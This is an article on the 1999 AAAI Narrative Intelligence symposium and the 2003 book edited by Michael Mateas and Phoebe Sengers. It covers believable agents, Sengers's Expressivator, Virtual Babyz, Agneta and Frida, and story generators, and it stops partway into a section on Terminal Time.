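# Narrative Intelligence: the 1999 symposium and 2003 book of Michael Mateas and Phoebe Sengers

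## What was Narrative Intelligence, and how did it become a symposium and a book?

Narrative Intelligence (NI) is the human ability to organise experience into stories. Researchers in artificial intelligence also use the term for their work on computer systems that model or support this ability. Computer scientists Michael Mateas and Phoebe Sengers organised a symposium on the subject in November 1999 and edited a book on it in 2003, both titled *Narrative Intelligence*.

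The definition comes from David Blair and Tom Meyer, who wrote about tools for interactive cinema in 1997. Mateas and Sengers (1999) adopted it in *Narrative Intelligence*, their introduction to the symposium papers, and illustrated it with a piece of gossip. Frank and Barb have had a fight because Barb is sick of Frank letting the dog on the bed, and the speaker always told Frank that such permissive ways would lead to trouble. The speaker gives the quarrel meaning by adding a cause, a fault of character and an ignored warning. The psychologist Jerome Bruner had argued that people understand intentional action in this way, by fitting it into a story. Several NI researchers concluded from Bruner's argument that an artificial character will make more sense to people if its behaviour is structured like a story.

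Later writers have used the term differently. Riedl (2016), in *Computational Narrative Intelligence*, defines it as the ability to craft, tell, understand and respond emotionally to stories, and proposes giving computers that ability. Mateas and Sengers started from people, so their subject could include a program that understood no stories, if it helped someone tell one or find one in what they saw.

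### The Oz Project and its characters

In 1999 Mateas was at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh and Sengers was at GMD, Germany's national research centre for information technology. Both came from the Oz Project, Joseph Bates's group at Carnegie Mellon. The group had by then spent ten years working on computer characters and interactive drama, meaning stories that the audience takes part in and can change. Mateas described the group's design in *An Oz-Centric Review of Interactive Drama and Believable Agents* (1999). The characters are in a simulated world, which the user sees through some form of presentation, such as a camera angle or a style of prose. A drama manager, a program with access to everything in that world, tries to steer events towards a story, for instance by inducing a character to do something or by adding a new one.

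The characters are believable agents. The word "believable" comes from animation and the other character arts, and doesn't mean truthful. A believable character seems alive, acts in ways that make sense and lets the audience suspend disbelief. It need not be realistic (Mateas's example is Bugs Bunny) or clever. The Oz group drew up a list of requirements from what animators and a teacher of playwriting had written about their craft. A character needs emotions, relationships that change, and drives of its own that it pursues even when nobody is interacting with it. Above all, it needs a personality that shows in how it moves as well as in how it thinks. Early examples were the woggles, three agents in a world called Edge of Intention. Loyall and Bates report that the group first showed them at an exhibition of AI-based art in 1992.

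A character of this kind has to react quickly and do several things at once, so the group borrowed from behaviour-based AI. A classical AI program repeatedly updated an internal model of the world, computed a plan and carried it out. A behaviour-based agent has no central plan. Its builder writes many separate behaviours, such as eating or exploring, and specifies when each is appropriate. Those conditions change constantly, both inside the agent and around it, so the behaviours compete from moment to moment for control. Mateas credited such systems with the savvy of insects, which helps a character stay responsive, but he admitted that characters such as Hamlet and Bugs Bunny are not much like insects.

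To create a character such as James Bond in Hap, the Oz group's programming language for believable agents, an author chooses the high-level goals that make Bond who he is, then writes several behaviours by which he might pursue each one. A behaviour can be as large as having fun or as small as moving the body to open a door. Many behaviours have subgoals, which have further behaviours beneath them. Each behaviour has its own conditions, based on what has just happened, how Bond is feeling and what is going on nearby.

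Mateas compared this with two other ways of making a Bond. A designer could start from a general theory of personality and set its parameters for Bond (introvert or extrovert, thinking or feeling), but Mateas doubted that any set of parameters could produce both Bambi and the Terminator. Or a designer could build simple low-level mechanisms and wait for a personality to emerge, but then the artist can only guess at the result. Hap gives the artist control at every level, but the artist must craft each character individually. Sengers later built her own system, the Expressivator, as an extension of Hap.

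### Why AI dropped stories, and how they came back

Mateas and Sengers presented NI as a return to an old interest. In the 1970s and early 1980s, Roger Schank's group at Yale studied what a person has to know to understand ordinary language. Much of a sentence's meaning depends on the sentences around it and the reader's experience, so the group soon began working on stories. Its program SAM used scripts, which record the usual causal chain in a stereotyped situation such as a restaurant meal. TALE-SPIN made up stories about animals from Aesop by giving the characters goals and ways of reaching them, then telling what resulted from their efforts. Other members of the group modelled how ideology biases a reader's understanding and how one story reminds people of another.

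Mateas and Sengers gave two reasons for the decline of this work. First, the programs depended on knowledge that researchers had entered by hand, so each worked only in a very narrow domain, and the editors thought the labour needed to widen it was probably infeasible. Second, funding for AI became scarce during the slump known as the AI Winter, and researchers turned to constrained problems with measurable results and immediate uses. The editors suggested that the second cause mattered more. There is reason to doubt this, since more patient funders would not have made the hand-coding any more feasible. Sustained work on narrative disappeared from AI, with a few exceptions such as Erik Mueller's model of daydreaming and Scott Turner's model of storytelling.

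Other parts of computer science were meanwhile moving towards the humanities. Interface designers, who had once focused on hardware, were now studying the whole social setting in which people use a machine. They borrowed ethnography from the social sciences and worked by building rough prototypes and revising them. Some then turned to storytelling. Abbe Don modelled an interface on oral storytellers, who adapt the tale to the audience's reactions, and Brenda Laurel organised interface design by Aristotle's categories for drama. Hypertext researchers took up narrative too, and it reappeared in AI as interactive fiction, including Bates's work. The editors argued that these fields had made it respectable again for researchers to build something in order to find out what to think about next.

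### Can anyone test such work?

The editors based that argument on the claim that the human use of narrative is too complex for anyone to model completely, and that without complete models there can be no decisive tests. A discipline that insists on decisive tests therefore excludes narrative. They quoted Schank, who wrote in 1981 that tests in AI are "never completely decisive" because the theories behind them are never complete.

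For whole theories of narrative this seems right. When a story program fails, the cause may be the theory or any of the countless everyday facts the program lacks, and its builder can't tell which from the failure alone. Believable agents raise another difficulty. Mateas pointed out that Mickey Mouse is not the solution to any general problem. He argued that a believable agent succeeds if the audience finds it believable, so counting the problems it can solve measures the wrong thing.

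Even an incomplete theory can make small claims that could turn out to be false. Mateas and Sengers noted that researchers usually define story understanding as the ability to summarise a story or to answer questions about what it leaves unstated. Anyone can mark a program's answers to such questions. Researchers can also measure how an audience perceives a character by showing viewers two versions of it and asking what each is doing and why.

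One of the symposium's papers shows why the comparison between versions matters. Justine Cassell and Jennifer Smith described a laptop that matched people's travel writing with historical travelogues. The quality of the matching made little difference, because people could always find some connection between two stories. Mateas and Sengers enjoyed this as an example of human narrative intelligence. It is also a problem for anyone who judges a system by how satisfied its users are, since the users may have made most of the connections themselves.

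Researchers at later meetings discussed the problems of having no common tests. Andrew Stern, a designer of computer characters who had contributed to the 1999 symposium, attended a successor event eight years later. In *Intelligent Narrative Technologies 2007*, Stern (2007) reported Mateas's opinion that the field had too much theory and architecture, few working demonstrations and even fewer systems that the public could play. Mateas now called playable systems crucial for testing the theorists' claims. People at the meeting also wanted a standard platform so that groups could share results. *Computational Models of Narrative* (2010), the published review of a 2009 workshop, similarly called for a standard bank of annotated stories modeled on the Penn Treebank, a collection of sentences with their grammar marked up that language researchers share.

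None of this proves that loose standards held the field back, because interactive stories are also hard to build. Public play is a test, though not the decisive one that Mateas and Sengers thought impossible in their 1999 introduction, and they had offered little in place of such a test.

### The reading group and the symposium

The name "Narrative Intelligence" began with Marc Davis and Michael Travers, two students at the MIT Media Lab. They came from different backgrounds and started an underground reading group, hoping to find a common language for AI, literary theory, media studies and interface design. The group lasted many years and drew other students, faculty and guests. Mateas and Sengers counted it among the first to take up narrative again. Davis and Travers wrote the group's history for the symposium.

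The symposium met on 5–7 November 1999 at a resort hotel in North Falmouth, Massachusetts. It was one of five that the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) held there in parallel. The organisers, Mateas and Sengers (2000), reported in *Symposia Reports* that over 50 researchers came. AAAI's list of papers has 27 titles besides the editors' introduction. Bates's company Zoesis gave its first public demonstration at the symposium. By Stern's account, the attendees were more mixed than at the 2007 symposium, where almost everybody was an academic computer scientist and hardly anyone came from industry or the arts.

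The editors sorted the papers into five themes:

- what narrative is;
- systems, mostly story generators, that rest on a firm view of what a story is;
- support for people's own narrative ability;
- the design of interactive stories;
- agents that use narrative or appear in it.

The organisers' report lists questions that people found they shared. Some were technical, such as how to create characters whose interactions produce a story, or what properties a system needs for a user to see a story in it. Others concerned society, such as how these systems might help people learn about and communicate their values, and how to get money for them from both technical and arts funders. The organisers also ask, without answering, what happens when nobody can distinguish an agent's use of narrative from a person's, and whether that is a good goal. The Oz Project's own principles suggest that the goal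 is at least unnecessary, since a believable character can be an artistic abstraction like Bugs Bunny, whom nobody mistakes for a real rabbit.

Mateas and Sengers called NI humanistic AI. They observed that AI researchers often borrow from other disciplines, but seldom mainly from the humanities. NI, by contrast, drew on art, drama, literary studies and cultural studies as well as psychology. People in these disciplines use "narrative" to mean quite different things: a story an author tells to an audience, the coherence a person gives to their own life, the shared memory of a group, even an entire worldview. The editors therefore treated narrative as a "family resemblance concept", a term for a set of overlapping ideas with no single definition, and asked researchers to make clear which sense they meant.

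They also warned that computer scientists, who prefer general and abstract formulations, can forget why they made a simplification, or that they made one at all. Every system requires some simplification. TALE-SPIN reduced a story to characters pursuing goals, which did no harm as a way to get a program running but would mislead a researcher who came to think that stories contain nothing else.

The broad view of narrative has a drawback that the editors did not discuss. If "narrative" covers fairy tales, lives and worldviews, it is hard to imagine evidence against the claim that people make sense of the world through it. Bruner's narrower claim, about intentional action, is more useful to someone building an agent because it suggests what to change in the agent's behaviour.

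### The book

John Benjamins published Mateas and Sengers's *Narrative Intelligence* (2003) in a series on consciousness research. Its 18 chapters begin with an introduction by the editors and a history of the reading group by Davis and Travers. The rest are in four parts, on human narrative, story generation, agents and narrative, and the analysis of "the stories we tell". The introduction has the same title as a chapter Sengers wrote alone for a 2000 collection edited by Kerstin Dautenhahn, but it is a different text.

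Thirteen of the chapters correspond to symposium papers. The other five are by Bruner, by Laurel, by the AI researcher and critic Philip Agre, by Sengers on her own agents, and by Mateas with Steffi Domike and Paul Vanouse on a program called Terminal Time. Fifteen symposium papers have no counterpart in the book, including R. Michael Young's on plot as a planning problem and Ruth Aylett's on emergent narrative, the idea that a story can arise from characters acting on their own.

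Nick Montfort reviewed the book that autumn in *Narrative Intelligence at Last* (Montfort, 2003), on a blog shared with Mateas. Montfort praised the book's range but expected most readers to find a few gems and some essays of no use to them, and was unsure whether "field" was the right word for NI. Montfort also noted that the Media Lab's NI mailing list had gone quiet, and asked whether NI had already served its purpose. Mateas replied that it had not. Most other work on computers and narrative, Mateas wrote, treated stories as a source of metaphors for designers, as literature, or as fixed material inside a game, while NI researchers were concerned with how a program generates or understands a story and how a person interprets one.

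## Why did Sengers think an agent's behaviour should read as a story, and did her system show it?

Sengers thought viewers struggled to understand behaviour-based agents because the agents switched between activities for no visible reason. She built the Expressivator to make the reasons visible and used it to create one character. She never studied whether viewers understood that character any better.

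Sengers first made the case in her doctoral thesis, *Anti-Boxology* (1998), and then in a chapter of the 2003 book. Another version of the chapter, *Schizophrenia and Narrative in Artificial Agents* (2004), appeared in the collection *First Person*. Mateas and the anthropologist Lucy Suchman replied to that version, which is free to read online.

### From abrupt switching to narrative cues

The behaviours of a behaviour-based agent refer to one another as little as possible. Sengers observed that as they compete for control, the agent jumps suddenly from one short spell of activity to another. A programmer can smooth over the jumps by hand when there are only a few behaviours, but the interactions soon become unmanageable as more are added. The roboticist Rodney Brooks listed building an agent that could combine more than a dozen behaviours as one of the field's challenges.

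Viewers don't know how the builder divided up the code. They see a sequence of behaviours and assume that they are related, so they look for a reason when the behaviour changes suddenly. Often the program doesn't represent the reason in a form it could show them. In Bruce Blumberg's Hamsterdam system, for example, each possible behaviour receives a number, and the agent performs the one with the highest number. There may be a good reason for an agent to stop eating and run, but it is in the equations that produced the numbers.

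Sengers based her account of what viewers look for on Bruner's narrative psychology. On this account, people explain inanimate objects by causes and rules, but make sense of intentional actions by fitting them into a story. To do this, they ask what the person wanted and felt, and how the action relates to the person's other behaviour. In her thesis, Sengers gave the example of a man who sees that a light is out and kills himself. This makes no sense until the listener learns that he kept a lighthouse, a ship had run aground in the dark, and he blamed himself.

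Sengers concluded that an agent should give viewers visible cues that help them read its behaviour as a story, but she didn't claim that every machine needs them. A robot vacuum cleaner can jump between activities and still clean the floor. The cues matter for a character in a drama, and perhaps for a semi-autonomous robot whose human operator has to understand quickly what it is doing.

The conclusion doesn't follow from Bruner alone, because people are so good at finding stories. Sengers observed that when two spheres with eyeballs flatten and move towards each other, viewers often say the spheres are getting into a fight. She inferred that small cues are enough. But viewers may also invent reasons for abrupt changes without any help, much as the users of Cassell and Smith's laptop found connections between almost any two stories. An experiment would be needed to show whether added cues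 improve understanding.

### The analogy with psychiatry

Sengers called the agents' disjointed behaviour schizophrenia. She drew on R. D. Laing, a psychiatrist who criticised how his own profession treated its patients. Laing described a patient, Julie, whose speech and gestures changed from moment to moment, as if several partial systems were trying to speak through the same mouth. He also argued that psychiatrists made such patients harder to understand by reducing people who already felt split up to lists of separate symptoms. Erving Goffman's *Asylums* (1961) similarly described how psychiatric institutions turned each inmate into an object to be processed through their routines.

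Laing and Aaron Esterson proposed interpreting patients' behaviour in the light of their lives, and published eleven cases in which they thought this had worked. One patient believed that other people controlled her thoughts. Her parents regularly told her that they knew what she was thinking better than she did. Sengers compared the separate behaviours that AI engineers give an agent to the separate symptoms that psychiatrists see in a patient, and thought a story could reconnect either.

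This analogy rests on a contested view of schizophrenia. Laing and his colleagues were called "antipsychiatrists" because they opposed mainstream psychiatry, and a delusion that makes sense given someone's family life may still have other causes. In the thesis, Sengers cautioned that schizophrenia was also a serious condition and that she was not suggesting treatments. In the chapter, she told engineers who doubted the cultural theory that they could treat it as a heuristic and, if an agent's behaviour seemed fragmented, try designing the agent with its social and cultural setting in mind. That is a fair reply, since a doubtful analogy can still suggest a good design, but an engineer who treats the theory this way has no evidence from psychiatry that the design will work.

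### How the Expressivator works

Sengers originally planned to add transitions to Hap that would blend one behaviour into the next, so that viewers wouldn't notice the change. She changed her mind after studying *Luxo, Jr.*, an animated film about two desk lamps, and asking the animator Steve Curcuru to analyse it separately. Curcuru described a recurring pattern in which a lamp does something, holds still, and then does something different. This kind of transition draws attention to the change in behaviour, and the pause explains it by suggesting to the audience that the lamp has been thinking and has changed its mind.

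The finished system follows the rule that the designer should keep behaviours as simple as possible and put the effort into showing how they connect. Sengers built the Expressivator's mechanisms around three of the ten properties of narrative that Bruner had listed.

By "context-sensitivity and negotiability", Sengers meant that an event has no fixed meaning, because people interpret it in light of its setting and what they already know. The same head movement can be a nod in one scene and an attempt to shake a faulty light back on in another. To account for this, she divided up the agent in a new way. A *sign* is a small set of movements that viewers are likely to read in a particular way. A *low-level signifier* combines signs and other actions into an activity that viewers should recognise, such as sighing. A *high-level signifier* combines several low-level signifiers into a larger activity,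 such as moping by a fence.

Sengers used a game of Follow the Leader to show how this changes a design. She had earlier programmed the game for the Oz Project's woggles, with one behaviour for copying the leader's jumps, one for copying its squashes, and one for catching up. The game worked, but each behaviour checked on the leader separately, usually without moving the woggle's eyes, so viewers couldn't see that the woggle was watching. For the Expressivator she sketched a version divided into the things she wanted a viewer to notice: watching the leader, copying it, and catching up.

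The agent also keeps a record of what it has communicated. Each entry has a label, such as "noticed possible insult", and a time, and may have details such as who gave the insult. Checking which signifiers are running would not be enough, because viewers take time to recognise a behaviour. If a character starts banging its head on the ground, they have to see a few blows before they realise what it is doing. The agent therefore records a sign only after making the movements that express it, and a signifier only after the necessary signs. Other behaviours can then check the record before they act. The record is only the designer's estimate, because nothing in this mechanism checks what a viewer has understood.

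Bruner's second property, intentional state entailment, means that what characters think and feel about events matters at least as much as the events. Sengers implements this with the *transition*, a short behaviour that takes over from the old signifier and shows why the agent is about to start the new one. Each transition has a *trigger* and a *daemon*. The trigger checks for the conditions that call for a change, then records which behaviour should stop, which should start, and why ("afraid_of_overseer", for instance). The daemon, a piece of code that responds to such records, selects how to act out the reason. Separating the two is useful because one reason can need several expressions. If Sengers's lamp character is frightened while its light is on, it turns to face the threat and cowers. If its light is out, it can't see, so it whirls around to find the threat.

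Diachronicity, the third property, means that a narrative relates events over time. Ordinary behaviours can't express such relations because they have no access to one another. The Expressivator gives them *metalevel controls*, which let one behaviour detect what else is running or has recently run, delete another behaviour, start a new one, or change how another behaves. A transition needs these controls to end one activity and begin the next. It can also affect the activity that follows, so that a character forced into an unpleasant task keeps shooting annoyed glances at whoever imposed it.

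### The Patient and the Overseer

Sengers tried the system in the Industrial Graveyard, a virtual junkyard where a discarded lamp called the Patient tries to get by while the Overseer watches it. At one point the Patient reads a schedule of daily activities posted on a fence. The Overseer comes over, changes the time to ten o'clock and makes the Patient exercise, as the schedule prescribes for that hour.

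Without a transition, the Patient starts exercising as soon as it senses the Overseer. Sengers pointed out that this is excellent by the usual standards of agent design, because the response is correct and immediate. But viewers see nothing that connects the exercise to the Overseer, the clock and the schedule.

With a transition, the Patient glances at the approaching Overseer and goes back to reading. Suddenly it gives a start, looks round again, and checks the time and the schedule. Then it whirls to face the Overseer and exercises frantically, slowing down as the Overseer leaves. Viewers have already seen that the Patient is terrified of the Overseer, so the mild first glance suggests that the Patient hasn't yet taken in who is there.

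The chapter gives only this example. The thesis adds the Patient's death, in which the Overseer lowers a death ray over the lamp while the lamp is banging its head to repair its light. In the version without transitions, the Patient cowers as it has many times before, and one viewer mistook the death ray for an X-ray machine. In the version with transitions, the Patient looks slowly up at the machine, turns trembling to the viewer, and then does both again. Sengers reported that in demonstrations this version gave people a better idea of what was happening and made them pity the lamp far more.

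### What the evidence supports

Those demonstrations are the only evidence from viewers. Sengers had planned a user study, with help from the researcher James Lester, but it never took place, and she wrote that testing had turned out to be beyond the scope of the thesis. She called the idea that such agents would seem more understandable and more alive an "as yet untested hope". The demonstrations can't show whether they do, particularly because people read a brochure before using the system and may have got part of their understanding from that.

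She did propose a suitable test. People would use the system with or without transitions and say aloud what they thought the agent was doing and why, and researchers would compare their answers with the designer's intentions. A third version, with pauses and movements that lasted as long as the transitions but explained nothing, would be a useful addition, because extra time alone might help viewers follow a change. Sengers doubted that statistics across many users were the right measure, since an agent, like a novel, might matter enormously to a few people and little to most. That is a good argument about artistic worth, but it is weaker as an objection to testing whether people can tell why a lamp has started to exercise.

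Any such test would also have needed better animation. Sengers admitted that viewers sometimes couldn't interpret the Patient's simplest movements, and that the approach fails if a sigh looks like a cough. The problem came partly from Hap, which sent commands such as "jump" to a separate motor system that decided the exact timing. Sengers needed about five minutes to make a good head-banging movement in an ordinary animation editor. Getting something similar out of Hap took days, and the lamp often seemed to be nodding or having a seizure instead.

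There is better evidence that a designer can manage the extra work. For the Patient, Sengers wrote only 15 transitions between its eight high-level signifiers and 25 between its 16 low-level ones. Eight signifiers make 56 ordered pairs (8 × 7), and order matters because the change from reading to exercising needs a different explanation from the change back. She needed fewer transitions because many of the possible changes made no sense for the character. Some transitions were also generic and led to a given behaviour from any other, so one could replace several.

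The hierarchy also reduced the number of transitions needed, because low-level signifiers need transitions only within the same high-level signifier. A hundred low-level signifiers make 9,900 ordered pairs, but dividing them into ten groups of ten leaves only 990, with 900 within the groups and 90 between them. This makes larger characters more feasible, though still laborious. A fuller design for the Patient, which Sengers never finished implementing, already called for 27 high-level transitions.

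Sengers also found behaviours much easier to coordinate in the Expressivator than in plain Hap, where an interrupted behaviour stayed dormant and could resume long after it had stopped being relevant. She built the Overseer in Hap and spent days trying to get each of its few behaviours to run at the right time. She eventually gave it the Expressivator's ability to delete old behaviours. This is one programmer's account of her own system, but she describes the problem and the fix specifically enough for another programmer to check.

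### Plans, scripts and conversations

In *Understanding Narrative is Like Observing Agents*, a paper for the 1999 symposium, Boella, Damiano and Lesmo took the opposite approach, proposing to build a program that understands stories by working out the characters' plans and intentions. It would use a model first developed for interpreting dialogue. If people understand stories in this way too, recognising plans is a more basic skill than understanding stories, and an agent needs to make its plans clear whether or not its behaviour resembles a story.

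The Patient's transitions reveal reasons, which would make them good design on either view, so even a successful test of them wouldn't show that Bruner was right. The two views might differ about surprises. Bruner held that a story needs a breach of expectations, and Sengers inferred that an agent should not be entirely predictable. Someone who only wanted to make plans easy to recognise would have less reason to want surprises.

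Suchman raised a more fundamental objection in *Lucy Suchman responds* (2004). She distinguished a narrative designed to be understood from the way people come to understand each other, jointly and as they go along. Nobody writes down a person's reasons in advance or can keep a definitive record of what that person has communicated. "Life is only metaphorically a story," Suchman wrote, and she suggested that Sengers might describe her work as a new genre of animation.

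Sengers accepted much of this in *Phoebe Sengers responds in turn* (2004). She agreed that the Patient was not alive and said she had made it a cartoon so people could see that somebody had built it for a purpose. She also conceded, as she had in her thesis, that she had offered "prepackaged narrative", having fixed every behaviour and transition in advance and left the audience little to interpret.

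Sengers contrasted the Patient with Petit Mal, a robot by the artist Simon Penny. Petit Mal does little more than navigate and avoid obstacles, yet people see many meanings in its behaviour, and Penny doesn't try to steer them towards any one. Sengers thought this made it livelier than the Patient. She also doubted that a robot could have much more complex behaviours without limiting how people could interpret it, and suggested that somebody try for something in between.

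Suchman's point limits what Sengers could claim for her method but doesn't refute the method. Films and novels are also fixed in advance, yet audiences understand their characters. The Expressivator has no way for a viewer's misunderstanding to change what the agent does next, while people in a conversation notice such misunderstandings and correct them.

### Socially situated AI and critical technical practice

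Sengers presented the Expressivator as one case of a broader approach that she named *socially situated AI*. In this approach an agent is a form of communication between the person who designs it and the people who watch it. Sengers gave three postulates:

1. An agent can only be evaluated with respect to its environment, which includes its creators and observers.
2. Its design should focus on how it interacts with its physical and social surroundings.
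3. An agent is a representation, which reflects its makers' ideas of what it is to be alive or intelligent.

In *Michael Mateas responds* (2004), Mateas asked why Sengers's postulates were only about agents, and what would change if "AI system" replaced "agent" in them. His own Terminal Time produced documentaries and had no agent in any useful sense. Sengers replied that nothing would change. The postulates would even hold for any computational system, though in that form they would only repeat what specialists in human–computer interaction already knew. She had concentrated on agents because AI researchers think of them as autonomous, and so are especially likely to forget about the designer and the audience. Her reply strengthens the case for the postulates but leaves them less original, as a reminder to AI researchers of what a neighbouring field took for granted.

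Mateas and Sengers both saw their work as *critical technical practice*, Philip Agre's term for technical work that keeps questioning its own assumptions and uses the answers to build something different. As Sengers summarised Agre, a researcher meets a technical problem, examines it as a philosophical one, and returns with a technical solution. Mateas tended to begin with something he wanted to express as an artist and then look for the technology. Sengers thought this should count too, provided the work made sense both technically and critically.

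Her own work followed Agre's sequence. She says in her thesis that she spent years on technical fixes for incoherent agents, each of which seemed to repeat the original fault. She then compared AI with factory management, in which experts had broken skilled work into separate, standardised motions. The comparison convinced her that programmers have to divide an agent into parts, and that this division makes its behaviour incoherent. She therefore stopped trying to fix the agent's internals and turned to what the audience sees.

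Sengers considered whether she could have built the same technology without cultural theory, from art and animation alone. She thought that she probably could have, but most likely wouldn't have. The decision to make transitions explain a change, instead of hiding it, came from her study of *Luxo, Jr.*

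## What did the other contributors build, and what did they take a story to be?

Sengers took her idea of a story from Bruner, but the other contributors to the 1999 symposium did not agree on what a story was. Some treated it as a structure with a grammar, and others as a plan, an effect on the reader, or what happens when characters act on their own. The systems they described included a household of cartoon babies and a pair of animated women who make mocking comments about web pages. The book added a program that generates biased documentaries.

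### Six views of a story

R. Raymond Lang had the most formal view of what a story is. Lang asked what makes a report of events a story, and answered with a story grammar. Just as a grammar of English might state that a sentence consists of a noun phrase and a verb phrase, a story grammar might state that a story consists of a setting and some episodes, and then define the parts of an episode. David Rumelhart had proposed such a grammar in 1975, and researchers had since disagreed over whether the approach was worth pursuing. Lang added a formal theory of how a character's state of mind leads to its actions, and wrote a program that generated stories from the grammar.

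A builder can use a grammar to generate stories and to check whether a sequence of events counts as one. But the rules don't help anyone choose between two stories that both obey them. Frank and Barb's fight over the dog might follow the rules, but so might a fight that nobody would bother to gossip about.

Paul Bailey, a doctoral student at Edinburgh, thought that earlier work on storytelling programs had largely neglected the reader. Mateas and Sengers credited Bailey with dividing those programs into ones that modelled an author's thinking, the structure of a story, or the goals of its characters. Bailey's proposed generator would model the thoughts of an imagined reader and search for story elements that had the desired effect on that reader. It could therefore reject an episode that was well formed but dull. It would also need a very good model of what readers expect and guess, which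 Bailey was still developing in 1999.

If the audience can act in the story, the designer must also decide what happens when somebody spoils the plot. In *Notes on the Use of Plan Structures in the Creation of Interactive Plot*, Young proposed representing the plot as a plan, like those that AI programs make to reach a goal. The plan includes the user's actions as well as the characters', and its *causal links* record which events make later ones possible. For example, if the user is about to shoot a monster needed in a later scene, the system detects that the shot would break a causal link. It can then intervene, for instance by making the gun misfire, or rewrite the part of the plot the user hasn't seen yet.

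Young recognised that either response could go wrong. Users whose actions keep failing will stop feeling in control, while a plot that keeps changing may lose coherence. Young had no rule yet for choosing between them. Causal links aren't enough to make a story, since a plan for doing the laundry has them too. Young therefore wanted a separate theory of what gives a plan conflict or suspense, and had begun with suspense. Psychologists had suggested that readers feel more suspense when they can find fewer ways out for the hero. A program could count the solutions a user might think of, and change what the user knows to raise or lower that number. Young planned to test this but hadn't done so.

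Ruth Aylett wanted the story to emerge from the characters, which leaves no fixed plot for the user to break. There is some evidence that stories can emerge this way. When Andrew Stern's company put several of its virtual pets on the screen together, the designers were surprised to see small stories develop that nobody had programmed. But a story isn't guaranteed, because the characters might all behave in character without anything eventful happening.

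Chris Crawford, a game designer, thought that an algorithm could produce a well-formed story but only an artist could produce an interesting one, so he built the Erasmatron as a tool for authors. He hoped to end the argument over character versus plot by starting from verbs, the things that people in the story can do. In *Design Precepts for Erasmatron*, on the website Erasmatazz, he describes a language that spares authors much of the housekeeping of programming and makes syntax errors impossible. It still requires some mathematics, and he says such a system must be very complex before it gives reasonable results, which leaves the author with a lot of work. He later wrote in *A New Approach*, on the same site, that 25 years of working almost exclusively on verbs "didn't really work".

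Selmer Bringsjord and David Ferrucci doubted that a story has a simple definition. They believed that human literary creativity is beyond computation, and tried to imitate its results through clever engineering. Their program BRUTUS writes about betrayal in universities. According to Brown Alumni Magazine's *The End of Writer's Block* (2007), one of its stories fooled a British book agent in an informal newspaper experiment, though Bringsjord thought the program exposed the limits of computers. Builders without a general definition can concentrate on one theme, but they may have to start again for the next. BRUTUS wrote passable stories without such a definition, so the lack of one is weak evidence that computers can't write stories.

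The disagreement mattered in practice because a programmer needs to know what a program should produce. *Story Generator Algorithms*, a later handbook article, still attributes much of the difficulty of story generation to the lack of a well-defined task.

### Virtual Babyz

Stern's company had sold over two million copies of its virtual dogs and cats by 1998. It wanted stories to happen more reliably in its next product, which Stern described in *Virtual Babyz* shortly before the product's release in October 1999. The Babyz are cartoon babies in a house full of things that cause trouble, such as food that splatters and a cookie jar on a high counter. The user can touch them with a hand-shaped cursor or speak to them in simple words.

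Each baby has many possible goals, and each goal has several plans for carrying it out. Some goals are narrative, such as playing a prank, and others are not, such as being tickled. Every goal has a *filter function*, code that computes the goal's current priority. When something happens, the program calls these functions and runs the goal with the highest priority while the others wait. The function for a prank gives that goal a high priority if a suitable toy has just come within reach.

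Two further mechanisms favour stories. The program regularly runs the filter functions even when nothing has happened, and only narrative goals respond then, according to the baby's personality. A naughty baby may therefore start a prank unprovoked. A drama manager also keeps count of the more dramatic goals and starts one if the user hasn't seen any for a while. Stern admitted that the filter functions were hard to balance, and that a programmer could easily make a behaviour happen far too often or too seldom.

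To play a prank, the baby looks for a good object, such as a glob of wet food, picks it up and throws it at another baby. It may then laugh, get angry or look ashamed, depending on whether the throw worked and whether the user praised or scolded it. If the user interrupts by tickling the baby, the program drops the prank, because the joke wouldn't be funny after the delay.

The baby responds differently to a dirty diaper. It sits still and makes the appropriate faces, and then the goal pauses so that the baby can play or explore. During the pause, the baby's movements, expressions and noises change. Later the goal resumes, and the baby cries or says "poo poo" until the user changes the diaper. This is another answer to the abrupt switching that worried Sengers. Stern let the unfinished goal affect whatever the baby did next, instead of adding a transition between activities.

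Longer stories depend on each baby's memory of how much it likes the user, the other babies and the objects it has met. Two babies that dislike each other may begin a rivalry, taking turns at pranks that grow from stealing a toy to messy food fights. The program stores the history of the rivalry instead of representing it as a single goal, and the drama manager uses this history to choose the next prank and its timing. The user can end the rivalry by keeping the babies apart or praising them when they get along.

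Stern's evidence of an effect on users consists of customer letters about the earlier dogs and cats. A teacher reported that a child had squirted the class's virtual cat until it ran away, which angered the other children. Another customer credited a virtual dog with helping them recover from anorexia. The letters show that some people became very attached to the characters, but not whether the new narrative goals added anything. Companies also tend to publish favorable letters.

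### Agneta and Frida

*Using Narratives, Humor, and Social Navigation*, by Svensson, Persson and Höök, describes Agneta and Frida, a mother and daughter who sit in armchairs on the user's desktop and watch the web browser as if it were television. They have three kinds of behaviour. Some remarks respond to the page or the user, such as a joke about a picture or a complaint about a missing file. The women also have a life of their own, in which they drink coffee, pick their noses and fantasise about killing a neighbour's poodle. The user can also start one of two longer plots, a comedy about poodles or a melodrama, each with about ten scenes spread over the session.

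The designers wrote the jokes about particular pages by hand. They hoped users would combine the pages and the characters' talk into one story, and remember the pages better as a result. Höök, Persson and Sjölinder (2000) tested the idea with 40 people, half of whom explored a set of web pages with the characters and half the same pages without them. Sengers had planned a similar comparison for the Expressivator but never ran it.

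Höök (2004) revisited the results in *User-Centred Design and Evaluation of Affective Interfaces*. The researchers had asked people to describe what happened, then compared words typical of a narrative with words about moving through a space. The wording was 68% narrative in the group with the characters and 45% in the other, a statistically significant difference. This doesn't by itself show that people connected the characters with the web pages, because anyone who has just watched two women gossip has more events to tell. A closer reading of the interviews suggested that users sometimes joined the two, but generally described the browsing and the characters as separate experiences.

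Memory didn't improve either. The group with the characters remembered 88% of the test pages they had seen, and the other group 89%. Scores this high left little room for improvement, so the test might have missed a small benefit. Höök concluded that the design had failed to turn the pages into one coherent narrative.

The characters did better as entertainment. People who browsed with them were in a better mood afterwards, although many also found them disturbing, especially those with more computer experience. The measures of enjoyment disagreed. One person smiled 7.5 times in ten minutes but rated the commentary 3 out of 7, while another smiled 1.2 times and rated it 6. Höök thought the measures captured different things, such as an immediate reaction to a joke and a later judgement of whether such jokes were acceptable. She wrote that the system would have looked very successful without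 the interviews.

### Terminal Time

Terminal Time makes a documentary about the last thousand years while its audience waits in the theatre. Mateas, Vanouse and Domike (2000) explained in *Generation of Ideologically-Biased Historical Documentaries* how the system turns the audience's opinions into a biased history. At three points the audience responds to multiple-choice questions, and the answer with the loudest applause wins. In one question, the audience chooses the most pressing issue facing the world from answers such as people turning away from God or machines becoming smarter than people.

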